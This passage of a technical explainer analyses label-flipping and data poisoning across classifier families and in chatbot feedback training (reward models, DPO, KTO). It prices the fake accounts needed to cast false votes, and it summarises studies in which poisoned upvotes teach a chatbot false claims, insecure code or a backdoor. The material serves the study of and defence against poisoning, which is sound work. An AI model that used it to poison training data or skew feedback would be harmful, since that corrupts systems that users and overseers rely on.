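The $0.26 buys only the verification. Worldwide average prices also vary by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of around $0.50, at which the 100 accounts would cost $50. Its averages give more weight to verifications that vendors have in large supply, whether or not anyone buys them.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the attacker had to pay for failures, 100 working accounts from the first vendor would cost about $124 at the average US price. A platform can also ban the network address used for a failed registration, so the attacker may need a supply of new ones.

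Ageing accounts can cost far more than verifying them. Community Notes accepts ratings only from accounts that are at least six months old and have a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues price such a number at $3 a month and estimate that ten ratings from ten accounts would cost $30.50, but this includes only one month of phone service. Keeping the numbers for all six months would raise the total to $180.50. At that rate, the 100 accounts in the illustration would cost about $1,800.

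Labour adds about $0.05 per vote in the same estimate, which assumes ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. For 500 votes that comes to $25, nearly as much as the US verifications cost. Automation could bring the labour cost close to zero.

Platforms also delete fake accounts, which the attacker then has to replace. When NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested bought engagement in 2024, X removed half of the fake accounts identified. If deleting an account also removes its votes, the survival rate may already include this loss, in which case adding it separately would count it twice.

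Other omissions make the estimate too high. An attacker can reuse accounts for several goals, although accounts that repeatedly vote together are easier to detect. Compromised accounts, like those in the vote-gaming study by Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, need no new verification. An attacker can also buy activity instead of accounts. COTSI cites a 2022–23 study in which €10 bought 10,000 likes. At that rate 500 likes would cost €0.50, but a public like is easier to sell than a "not spam" click, which has to come from a mailbox that received the message.

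## How classifier families respond to wrong labels

The number of false labels an attacker needs also depends on the classifier family, a group of models that learn in the same way, such as word-counting filters or neural networks. Families differ in how many training examples contribute to each verdict. One wrong label makes little difference when thousands contribute, but when only a handful do, it can decide the verdict on similar inputs while having almost no effect on the rest.

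### What one wrong label does

In a naive Bayes filter, one wrong label matters more for rare words than for common ones. In the SpamBayes example, 100 messages contain "refinance", so relabelling one of them from "spam" to "not spam" lowers the word's score only from 0.80 to 0.79. A rarer word that occurs in four spam messages and one good one also starts at 0.80, but the same flip lowers its score to 0.60. SpamBayes softens these jumps, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues explain in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by mixing the raw score with a neutral value:

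adjusted score = (a × x + n × p) / (a + n)

Here p is the raw score, n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value and a is its weight. With x = 0.5 and a = 1, the rare word's score falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

One label affects the score of every word in the message, so poisoning with long messages does more damage. In the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues added 101 correctly labelled spam messages, about 1% of the total, to a training set of 10,000. Each contained 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of good mail. So few messages were enough because they can greatly change a word's score. For example, a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 good messages and in no spam has a raw score of 0, which rises to 0.83 once 101 spam messages contain it.

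The same team also tried to block individual emails, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a message and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training on a message changes the weights of its features in proportion to the error, which is the label (1 for spam, 0 for good mail) minus the score. If a spam message scores 0.95, a wrong "not spam" label gives an error of −0.95 and lowers the weights by 19 times as much as the correct label, with an error of 0.05, would raise them.

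The push from a wrong label weakens as the score falls, while the errors on correctly labelled messages grow. Suppose the training set contains 100 identical spam messages, one of them mislabelled. Training settles at a score of 0.99, where 99 errors of 0.01 cancel one error of 0.99. With 30 wrong labels, it settles at 0.70.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) also gives each feature a weight, but only training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the result. The SVM's raw score, f, is positive for spam and negative for good mail. The penalty for each training example, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y × f), where y is +1 for a "spam" label and −1 for "not spam". A spam message with a raw score of 3 has no penalty, and removing it would not move the boundary. If an attacker flips its label, the penalty rises to 4 and the message starts to affect the boundary.

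Ignoring the extra penalty that SVMs usually put on large weights, the total penalty for the 100 identical messages is lowest at a raw score of +1 while most of the labels are correct, and at −1 once most are wrong. Real messages only partly resemble each other, but the example shows how an SVM could withstand a growing number of wrong labels and then fail suddenly.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives a new message the most common label among the stored messages most similar to it. A mislabelled message can affect the result only if it is one of those neighbours. If the classifier uses a single neighbour, one mislabelled message determines the label of every new message closer to it than to any other stored message.

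Each tree in a random forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a message until it reaches a "leaf", a small group of training examples whose labels determine the tree's prediction. Every tree trains on a random resample of the training set, which has about a 63% chance of including any given example. With common settings, training continues until each leaf contains examples of only one class. A mislabelled example therefore creates small regions of wrong predictions in about 63% of the trees. Messages outside those regions are hardly affected, but the forest will probably misclassify an exact copy of the mislabelled example, because most trees will give it the wrong label.

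Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. A wrong label keeps producing a large error, so it may increasingly influence later trees. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) describes mislabelled data as a recognised weakness of boosting.

The last layer of a neural network often works like logistic regression on features that the earlier layers have learned, so a wrong label can change both the features and their weights. A large network may also memorise a mislabelled example, which changes the decision boundary near that example but leaves most other predictions the same. The effect of one wrong label depends on the network's size, the length of training and the random seed, so it is hard to calculate in advance. The same applies to reward models built from neural networks.

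### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can pick the training examples that best serve their goal, while random flips change labels regardless of how much each example affects the classifier. The difference in effect is easiest to calculate for a two-class nearest-neighbour classifier.

Suppose that all the stored messages around a target have the same true label, and that an attacker flips 20% of the training labels at random. A classifier that consults one neighbour is wrong 20% of the time. One that consults 15 is wrong only if at least eight of them have flipped labels, which has a probability of

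Σ C(15, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(15−j), for j from 8 to 15

or about 0.4%. C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j neighbours out of 15. The table gives the error rates for other cases.

| Neighbours consulted | 10% random flips | 20% random flips | 40% random flips | Chosen flips needed for one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 3 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 21.3% | 8 |

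Flipping the labels of eight of a target's 15 nearest neighbours is always enough to make a 15-nearest-neighbour classifier mislabel it. In a training set of 8,000, that is 0.1% of the labels. An attacker flipping labels at random would have to change 53% of them, or about 4,270, to flip eight of those 15 neighbours on average. Targets near the boundary need fewer chosen flips because their neighbours already disagree. If nine of the 15 have the true label, two flips are enough.

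Naive Bayes shows a similar gap between random and chosen flips. In the SpamBayes example, flipping 20% of the labels at random (400 of 2,000) leaves about 68 messages containing "refinance" in the spam pile and 32 in the good pile. The word's score falls to 0.68, which still indicates spam, whereas 32 chosen flips lower it to 0.50.

Random flips do even less damage when there are many classes. If an attacker flips 20% of labels at random in a two-class problem, a typical neighbourhood has 80% right labels and 20% wrong ones. With ten classes, the wrong labels are split among nine classes, so each gets only about 2%. A classifier that tolerates random flips on ten kinds of image may therefore tolerate them less well as a spam filter, which has only two classes.

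Early research on chosen label flips focused on SVMs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some training labels can damage an SVM, and proposed correcting how it measures similarity between examples. They tested both random and chosen flips on toy data, changing up to 40% of the labels, according to Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

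In 2012 Xiao and colleagues treated the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which was to find the combination of a fixed number of label flips that gives the retrained classifier the highest error. Bhargava and Stamp recount that Xiao's group studied linear and non-linear SVMs on synthetic and real data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from the same year, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov inserted specially crafted training examples instead of only changing labels.

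Finding the most harmful combination of label flips by brute force is impractical because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) therefore built up the set one flip at a time. At each step, their program tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time and keeps the flip that does the most harm on a separate set of examples. Choosing 20 flips this way takes 1,810 rounds of training. The method does not guarantee the most harmful combination, though for some linear models researchers can calculate the minimum number of flips exactly.

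When an attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the linear classifier's error rose to 2.8 times its clean level on breast cancer data, 6.0 times on images of the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 times on spam. These multiples describe a worst case, because the training sets had only 100 examples and the attacker knew the data, the features and the training method. The experiment did not include random flips for comparison, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the attacker's choice of which labels to flip.

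Paudice and colleagues expect aggressive attacks to flip the labels of examples far from the decision boundary, where a wrong label conflicts most strongly with the model. These wrong labels also stand out because the surrounding examples have the opposite label. When the team relabelled suspicious examples to match their neighbours, the error on the breast cancer and spam data returned to about its level with clean labels.

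### Three classifiers under the same random flips

Khan and Abusaqer compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees on two sets of small greyscale images: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each set has ten classes. They replaced 400, 800 or 1,600 of the 8,000 training labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy on 2,000 clean test images fell as follows:

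| Image set | Model | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% | Error at 20% / clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 points | 4.15 | 7.05 | 1.71 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 1.31 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 1.29 |
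| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 1.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.01 |

The forest lost the least in every comparison. On MNIST at 20%, its loss was 6.3 points smaller than logistic regression's. The choice of test images can't explain that gap, because it gives the difference a standard error of at most about 1.3 points. The result is also consistent with how forests work. Random flips create scattered pockets of wrong predictions in each tree, and the pockets differ enough between trees for the vote to cancel most of them.

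The order of the two linear models is much less certain. Logistic regression lost more accuracy on MNIST and the SVM lost more on Fashion-MNIST, but both gaps at 20% are small enough that the choice of test images could explain them. The order also depends on the measure used, because the two models started at different accuracies. At 20% on Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost more accuracy, but logistic regression's error grew by a slightly larger proportion.

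The SVM's accuracy loss on Fashion-MNIST also leveled off early. The first 400 flips lowered accuracy by 5.15 points, and 1,600 flips lowered it by only 6.00. Its accuracy before any flips was 76.65%, so it may already have fitted the training images poorly or too closely. If so, different settings could have changed its response to wrong labels.

Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed for the whole experiment. Another seed would have changed the training images, the flipped labels and the forest's trees. The forest's advantage is large enough that it would probably hold with other seeds on these two image sets. But the experiment tested random flips among ten classes, so it gives little information about how the forest would perform against an attacker who chooses which labels to poison.

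The forest lost this advantage in the backdoor experiment, where every poisoned image was stamped with a white square in the same corner and given the same false label. It gave the attacker's label to every stamped MNIST test image at all three poison rates, while its clean accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's success rates were 99.2%, 100% and 100%. The corner pixels are normally dark, so a tree can separate all the poisoned images from the rest by testing one corner pixel. Because the false labels on those images all agree, the vote among trees reinforces them.

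### Studies that produce a different ranking

Bhargava and Stamp found almost the opposite ranking in malware classification. They trained ten models on 8,054 programs from seven malware families and randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, and it collapsed after 70%. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, did slightly better at every level. The random forest started with higher accuracy than the SVM but declined almost steadily from the first flips, and Bhargava and Stamp rated it the least robust of the ten.

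An SVM that still works with 60% wrong labels is less surprising when there are seven classes. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, 40% of a family's examples keep the right label and each of the six wrong labels gets 10%. The right label stays the most common until the attacker has flipped about 86% of the family's labels, compared with 50% in a two-class spam filter. An SVM that compares families two at a time could therefore keep working even when most labels are wrong.

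The paper's introduction says the attack changed the test set, but its description of the experiments says the attack changed the training data. The description must be right, at least for the SVM, because if 60% of the test labels had been wrong, a model that correctly recognised every program would have scored only 40%.

The forest may have done badly because programs in one malware family resemble each other closely. Different trees might then rely on the same few mislabelled neighbours and make the same mistakes, which voting can't cancel, while the SVM's boundary depends on broad differences between families. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different features, class balances and possibly forest settings, any of which could account for the reversal.

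Models within one family can also behave very differently. Bhargava and Stamp found that a standard gradient boosting machine was nearly as robust as the perceptron, but XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular versions of the same method, were almost as fragile as the forest. Neural networks that processed the programs as images were fragile too. Categories such as "boosting" and "neural network" are therefore too broad to predict how much poisoning a model can tolerate.

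Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) obtained results consistent with Khan and Abusaqer's in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, which tested four models on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. Label flipping reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a deep neural network lost the most accuracy, while the random forest and gradient boosting were more stable. They do not report what share of labels they flipped, so the 40% loss cannot be compared with losses measured at a known share.

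Logistic regression also started far behind the forest on one of those datasets, with a clean accuracy of 83.9% against 99.3%. So the models that did worst after poisoning were partly those that had suited the data worst before it.

Lu and colleagues found that neural networks can be almost immune to simple label flips and still be vulnerable to more effective poison. They poisoned MNIST with data equal to 3% of the training set. False labels reduced accuracy by 1.52 points for logistic regression, 0.05 for a three-layer network and 0.01 for a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in images. The attack changed each digit's label y to 10 − y. Taken literally, this rule leaves every 5 unchanged, so the amount of mislabeled data may have been slightly below 3%.

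They then kept the labels correct and used an optimisation program to alter the poisoned images. The losses rose to 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the better attack even reversed the order of two networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Loss from false labels | Loss from optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 points | 4.29 points |
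| ResNet-18, a deeper network | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

A person who can only vote on other people's content cannot carry out the second attack. A spammer who writes the messages and votes on them has more freedom. However, the attacker in these experiments had access to the training data and the model, which a spammer would rarely have.

The reversal is most dramatic when the attack has a single target. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, used 30 two-class datasets made up of rows of numbers. For each target row, he replaced between one and five training rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. The training sets had at most 2,400 rows, so one copy was usually about 0.04% of the data. He counted only targets that the clean model had classified correctly:

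| Model | Success with 1 copy | Success with 3 copies | Success with 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| TabICL (pretrained neural network) | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN (pretrained neural network) | 65% | 97% | 99% |

Correctly labeled copies flipped none of the targets for the three retrained models (the forest, CatBoost and logistic regression), so the false labels caused the failures, not the copies themselves.

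The forest's result follows almost directly from its settings. It had 100 trees, and about 63 of them would have included any given copy in their training data. Training continued until every leaf contained a single class, so the target landed in a leaf with the wrong label in every tree that included the copy. The chance that 50 or fewer of the 100 trees include the copy is about 0.4%. The attack failed on 16 targets, all of which had an exact duplicate with the correct label elsewhere in the training data.

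CatBoost's trees were only six questions deep, so each had at most 64 leaves. A copy usually had to share its leaf with genuine rows, which probably explains why a single copy succeeded only about half the time. A forest with larger leaves might resist better for the same reason. Alparslan ran every model at its default settings and notes that stronger limits on the trained models could reduce the success rate.

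Logistic regression was hard to skew because each weight depends on the whole training set. One mislabelled copy changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. The exception was a credit card fraud dataset, where five copies succeeded against 56% of targets. Its training data contained only about four genuine cases of fraud, so the five rows falsely labelled "fraud" outnumbered them. As in Dahme's truck recordings, the mislabelled rows' share of one class mattered more than their share of the whole training set.

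TabICL and TabPFN use the labelled rows when they make a prediction, without retraining. TabPFN gives each row a weight and adds up the weights for each label, much like a nearest-neighbour vote. When one false copy succeeded, it received an average of 31% of the weight. It also raised the weight of genuine rows from the wrong class from 11% to 45%, and these two shares formed a majority only when combined. The attack barely changed these networks' performance on other rows.

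Alparslan selected datasets on which the two pretrained networks performed well, and logistic regression had the weakest clean performance of the five models. The exact percentages may not carry over to other data. Exact copies are still a realistic model for bulk spam, because a spammer can vote "not spam" on one message and then send thousands of nearly identical ones. If honest users have reported other copies as spam, their labels should offer some of the protection that genuine duplicates gave in the experiment.

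### A detector that failed between two doses

The effect of wrong labels does not always grow in proportion to their number. Ajmal and colleagues trained an intrusion detector that caught every attack when 10% of the hostile examples were relabelled as harmless, but missed 38.7% of attacks when 15% were relabelled.

Those two doses were 113 and 170 flips among 1,134 hostile examples, or 5.7% and 8.5% of all 2,000 examples available for training and model selection. The detector therefore failed with well under 15% of its data poisoned. These flips all made hostile traffic look harmless, so they could not cancel each other out, whereas Khan and Abusaqer's random flips spread their damage over ten classes.

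The class balance may explain part of the sudden change. After 113 flips, 1,021 of the 2,000 examples still had the label "hostile". After 170, only 964 did, so "harmless" had become the more common label. The classifier used the hinge loss. With this loss, a model's prediction for examples it can't tell apart can switch abruptly when the majority label among them changes. The classifier had only four input features and 24 adjustable parameters, so it may have been unable to separate some hostile traffic from harmless traffic. But it still caught 61% of attacks, so it was not labeling everything harmless.

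Another possible explanation is training instability. The five runs on clean data fell into two groups, with accuracies near 92% and 75%. At the highest dose of false labels, all five runs had similar accuracies, with a mean of 76.4%. The false labels may have pushed every run towards a poor solution that some runs reached even on clean data. If so, part of what looks like a poisoning threshold is a weakness the classifier already had.

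Testing more doses between 113 and 170 flips would help separate these explanations. If the majority label is responsible, the failure should begin at about 134 flips, where the two labels are equally common, and changing the original class balance should move that point. Repeating each dose with many more seeds would show whether the false labels create the poor solution or only make it more likely.

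## Poisoned votes on chatbot answers

Companies also train chatbots on user votes. Some votes compare two answers to the same prompt, and others give a single answer a thumbs up or down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company first uses the votes to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A false vote used this way can skew the chatbot only by first skewing the reward model.

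### Why a reward model is a classifier

People find it hard to say what score an answer deserves, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. A reward model therefore learns from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as binary classification. The input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

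P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. An attacker who swaps "preferred" and "rejected" on a pair flips its label.

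Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. The reward margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's, averaged over the test pairs.

The formula shows why poison can shrink the margin long before it affects accuracy. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. If an attacker swaps a share s of the labels at random, the share that favours A becomes

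0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same relation but lets s vary from pair to pair, because people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. With 10% of the labels swapped, 86% still favour A, and the best-fitting margin is 1.82. Swapping about 15% halves the margin, but A still scores higher until half the labels are swapped. When people are more evenly divided, halving the margin takes more swaps, but never more than 25% of the labels if the model fits them fully.

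### What random swaps do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both effects on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random, then trained two reward models on each version. These were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion.

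DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels (about 26,000) were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% (about 52,000) were. Wu calls these percentages half-effect doses (ED50), a measure that could also be used for other classifiers. Gemma's figure is above the theoretical limit of 25%, perhaps because the model didn't fully fit the labels in one pass through the data. It is also less certain than DeBERTa's, because it comes from a curve fitted across the wide gap between the 30% and 50% doses.

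Swapping 10% of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. But with 10% swapped, the poisoned DeBERTa preferred a different answer from the clean version on 11.3% of test pairs. Given the 0.9-point drop, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swaps may not have caused all of these changes, since two clean versions with different random seeds would probably disagree on some pairs too.

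Detecting a 0.9-point drop with that much disagreement would take about 11,000 pairs by the paired-test formula given earlier, more than the test set holds. This fits Wu's finding that comparing one clean model with one poisoned model reliably detected only swaps of 20% or more. Comparing several training runs of each version detected swaps as low as 10%. Such tests need a clean model, which an operator may not have if all its labels come from users.

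Poisoned reward models also relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 in the clean model and 0.29 in the model with 30% of labels swapped.

To test whether the poisoning would affect the answers users see, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. The clean reward model then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they were no better than random. But the poisoned model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. This was to be expected, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight of them. An operator who tracks only the reward model's own scores would therefore see apparent progress even from a useless model.

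Other evidence suggests that poisoning 10% of the votes can greatly affect the finished chatbot. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of flipped preferences cut the chatbot's win rate (how often its answers beat a rival's) by 30%.

Even the "0%" version of the data contained wrong labels. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The doses therefore measure swaps added on top of this disagreement, and the same number of swaps might have a different effect on cleaner data.

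### Close pairs and clear pairs

In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the training labels but chose them by margin. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest margins, where one answer was clearly better, left it largely intact. DeBERTa's predictions changed on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps, 23% after the large-margin swaps and 20% after random swaps.

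This is puzzling because when people are almost evenly split on a pair, its label is nearly random, and swapping it should lose little information. Paudice and colleagues, by contrast, expected aggressive attacks to flip labels far from the decision boundary. One possible explanation is that a small margin can also arise when the reward model has not yet learned what makes one answer better, in which case it would learn the most from the labels on close pairs. Wu similarly argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. False votes on such pairs would also be hard to spot because they look like honest differences of opinion.

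### Did the larger model resist better because of its size?

Gemma tolerated twice the share of swapped labels that DeBERTa did, but this comparison doesn't establish that size was the reason. DeBERTa is an encoder, which reads text in both directions at once, while Gemma is a decoder, which reads from left to right. The two were also pretrained on different text, and Gemma's learning rate was half of DeBERTa's. With only two models, any of these differences could explain the result. Isolating the effect of size would require testing several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data with comparable settings.

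Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, compared an encoder and a decoder that were much closer in size. In their scenario, a dishonest training platform flips labels only on pairs related to hate speech. Flipping all of these labels lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% for DistilBERT, the encoder, and from 66.7% to 63.4% for GPT-2 small, the decoder. The decoder again lost less, so architecture may account for part of Gemma's advantage. These accuracies cover all topics, so they probably understate the damage on hate speech.

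*DPOison-VL* (2026) reports no steady trend with model size within a single family. Its attack subtly alters images in the preference data of models that read both pictures and text. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was easier to attack on one task, and the 8-billion version was easier on another.

### Training on pairs and training on single votes

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot itself on pairs. It keeps a frozen copy of the original chatbot, the reference model, and scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it:

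score = β × log(probability under the chatbot / probability under the reference model)

The setting β controls how close the chatbot stays to the reference model. DPO puts the two answers' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to learn from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of feedback. KTO compares an answer's score with a reference point, which is roughly the average drift of the chatbot's answers away from the reference model. Training moves the scores of upvoted answers above that point and those of downvoted answers below it.

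The two methods treat surprising votes differently. In DPO, a pair's influence grows as the score of the answer labelled "preferred" falls further below the other answer's score. At three points below, the pair has 95% of the maximum influence. In KTO, a vote's influence shrinks as the answer's score moves away from the reference point in either direction. A thumbs up for an answer three points below the reference point has only about 18% of the maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO can therefore avoid learning from mislabelled examples, at the risk of also ignoring difficult but correct ones.

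This protection is missing when training begins, because the chatbot and the reference model are still identical. Every answer therefore has a score of zero, and every vote, true or false, has full influence. A false vote loses influence only after other votes have moved the scores against it, which may never happen on a subject that no honest user votes on.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when votes on a pair of answers conflict, DPO can favour the minority's choice if the original chatbot (the reference model) was much more likely to give it. With β at 0.1 and 60% of votes for answer A, DPO's ideal solution still favours answer B if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B as A. This can also hinder an attacker. At the same β, if the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to give a true answer as a false one, the false answer needs about two-thirds of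 the votes on that pair to become more likely.

Poison counts from the two methods are not directly comparable. Researchers who train KTO on paired data usually split each pair into one upvoted and one downvoted answer, so one swapped pair becomes two false votes. KTO's developers also recommend giving extra weight to upvotes when they are rare. With one upvote for every ten downvotes, each upvote, true or false, gets 10 to 15 times the weight of a downvote.

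### Teaching a chatbot false claims

Wu's experiments changed labels inside a finished dataset, which an ordinary user cannot do. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the chatbot to state a falsehood, then upvotes the false answers. In separate checks on three models, such prompts produced the false answer in 43% to 68% of attempts. At those rates, collecting 200 false answers would take roughly 290 to 470 prompts.

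In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO unless the table lists another method. They simulated the attacker's votes and mixed them with ordinary examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then tested the retrained chatbot on multiple-choice questions without the attacker's prompts, and on open-ended questions.

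| False content | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Multiple-choice result | Open-ended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | from 5% to 51% or 65% | little change |
| Invented animal, with DPO | 200 | 1,800 | 11% | 5% |
| Financial news | 200 | 1,800 | from 34% to 80.7% | little change |
| Financial news | 100 | 10,000 | from 34% to 73% | – |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | rose to 53% | 60% |

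For the invented animal, the result was 51% or 65%, depending on whether the attacker's prompts included the question later put to the chatbot. Each test question offered one true and one false statement, so random guessing would give 50%. At 51%, the chatbot had lost its strong preference for the truth but had not clearly come to favour the falsehood. The 65% result suggests a modest preference for the falsehood.

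The false financial news had a larger effect, although the clean chatbot already chose it 34% of the time. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary examples (about 1%), the attack raised that rate by 39 percentage points out of a possible 66. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of the data, but this needs testing on larger training sets.

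The ordinary examples may have diluted the attack so little partly because they came from a general dataset and mostly concerned other subjects. In a real service, many users might ask about the same financial news and downvote the false version, but few would ask about an animal that does not exist.

In most of these experiments, the chatbot's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack. However, the experiments assumed that every poisoned vote was used in training. The paper describes the attacker as a single user, but if only five votes per account were counted, the attacker would need 20 accounts to get 100 votes counted.

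### Where the votes had little effect

Most users ask a chatbot open questions, and the attack usually failed on these. In the animal and news tasks, Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. The chatbot went back to its original answers in every combination, even with 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

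The attack failed because the attacker's upvotes applied to answers given under unusual instructions, and what the chatbot learned from them mostly did not carry over to ordinary questions. KTO could still teach the false claim. When the researchers put false answers to ordinary questions directly in the training data, again with 2,000 examples and 10% poisoned, the chatbot repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers.

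Multiple-choice questions may also have made the attack look stronger than it was. They included the false claims, which came from the same pool of invented statements as the training examples, so some of the effect could be a preference for familiar wording. The multiple-choice and open-ended results are not exactly comparable, because the open-ended experiments used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one.

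The coding task was the exception, as the retrained chatbot wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a chatbot favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, feedback poisoning is a greater threat to a chatbot's habits than to its knowledge, but one coding flaw and a handful of false claims are too few to establish a general rule.

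The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The false claim about the animal appeared in 5% of open-ended answers, and the multiple-choice result was 11%. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model. Either way, both results are far below the 51% and 65% under KTO, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of the two methods' results as "comparable". The attack still had a measurable effect under DPO. The lower figures don't show that DPO is generally safer, because they come from one task and may depend on the training settings.

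*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited effects from DPO, even though its attacker could choose the text of the poisoned answers. The attack planted a backdoor that made a model express negative opinions about AI when a prompt touched on it. With 10% of pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The models had learned to rate the attacker's answer above the alternative, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote. A tester who measures only which of two answers a model prefers could therefore greatly overestimate the attack's effect on the answers users see.

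By contrast, the attacks with altered images in *DPOison-VL* had high success rates under DPO with only 2% of the preference data poisoned. That attacker could edit the training material, so the result is better evidence of what such access makes possible than of what votes can do.

### Computing the smallest number of flips

The minimum for an attacker who can flip any label in the dataset is easiest to define if the chatbot is as simple as the reward model described earlier, with fixed features and one weight for each. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that in this version of DPO, each flip changes the training signal by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are.

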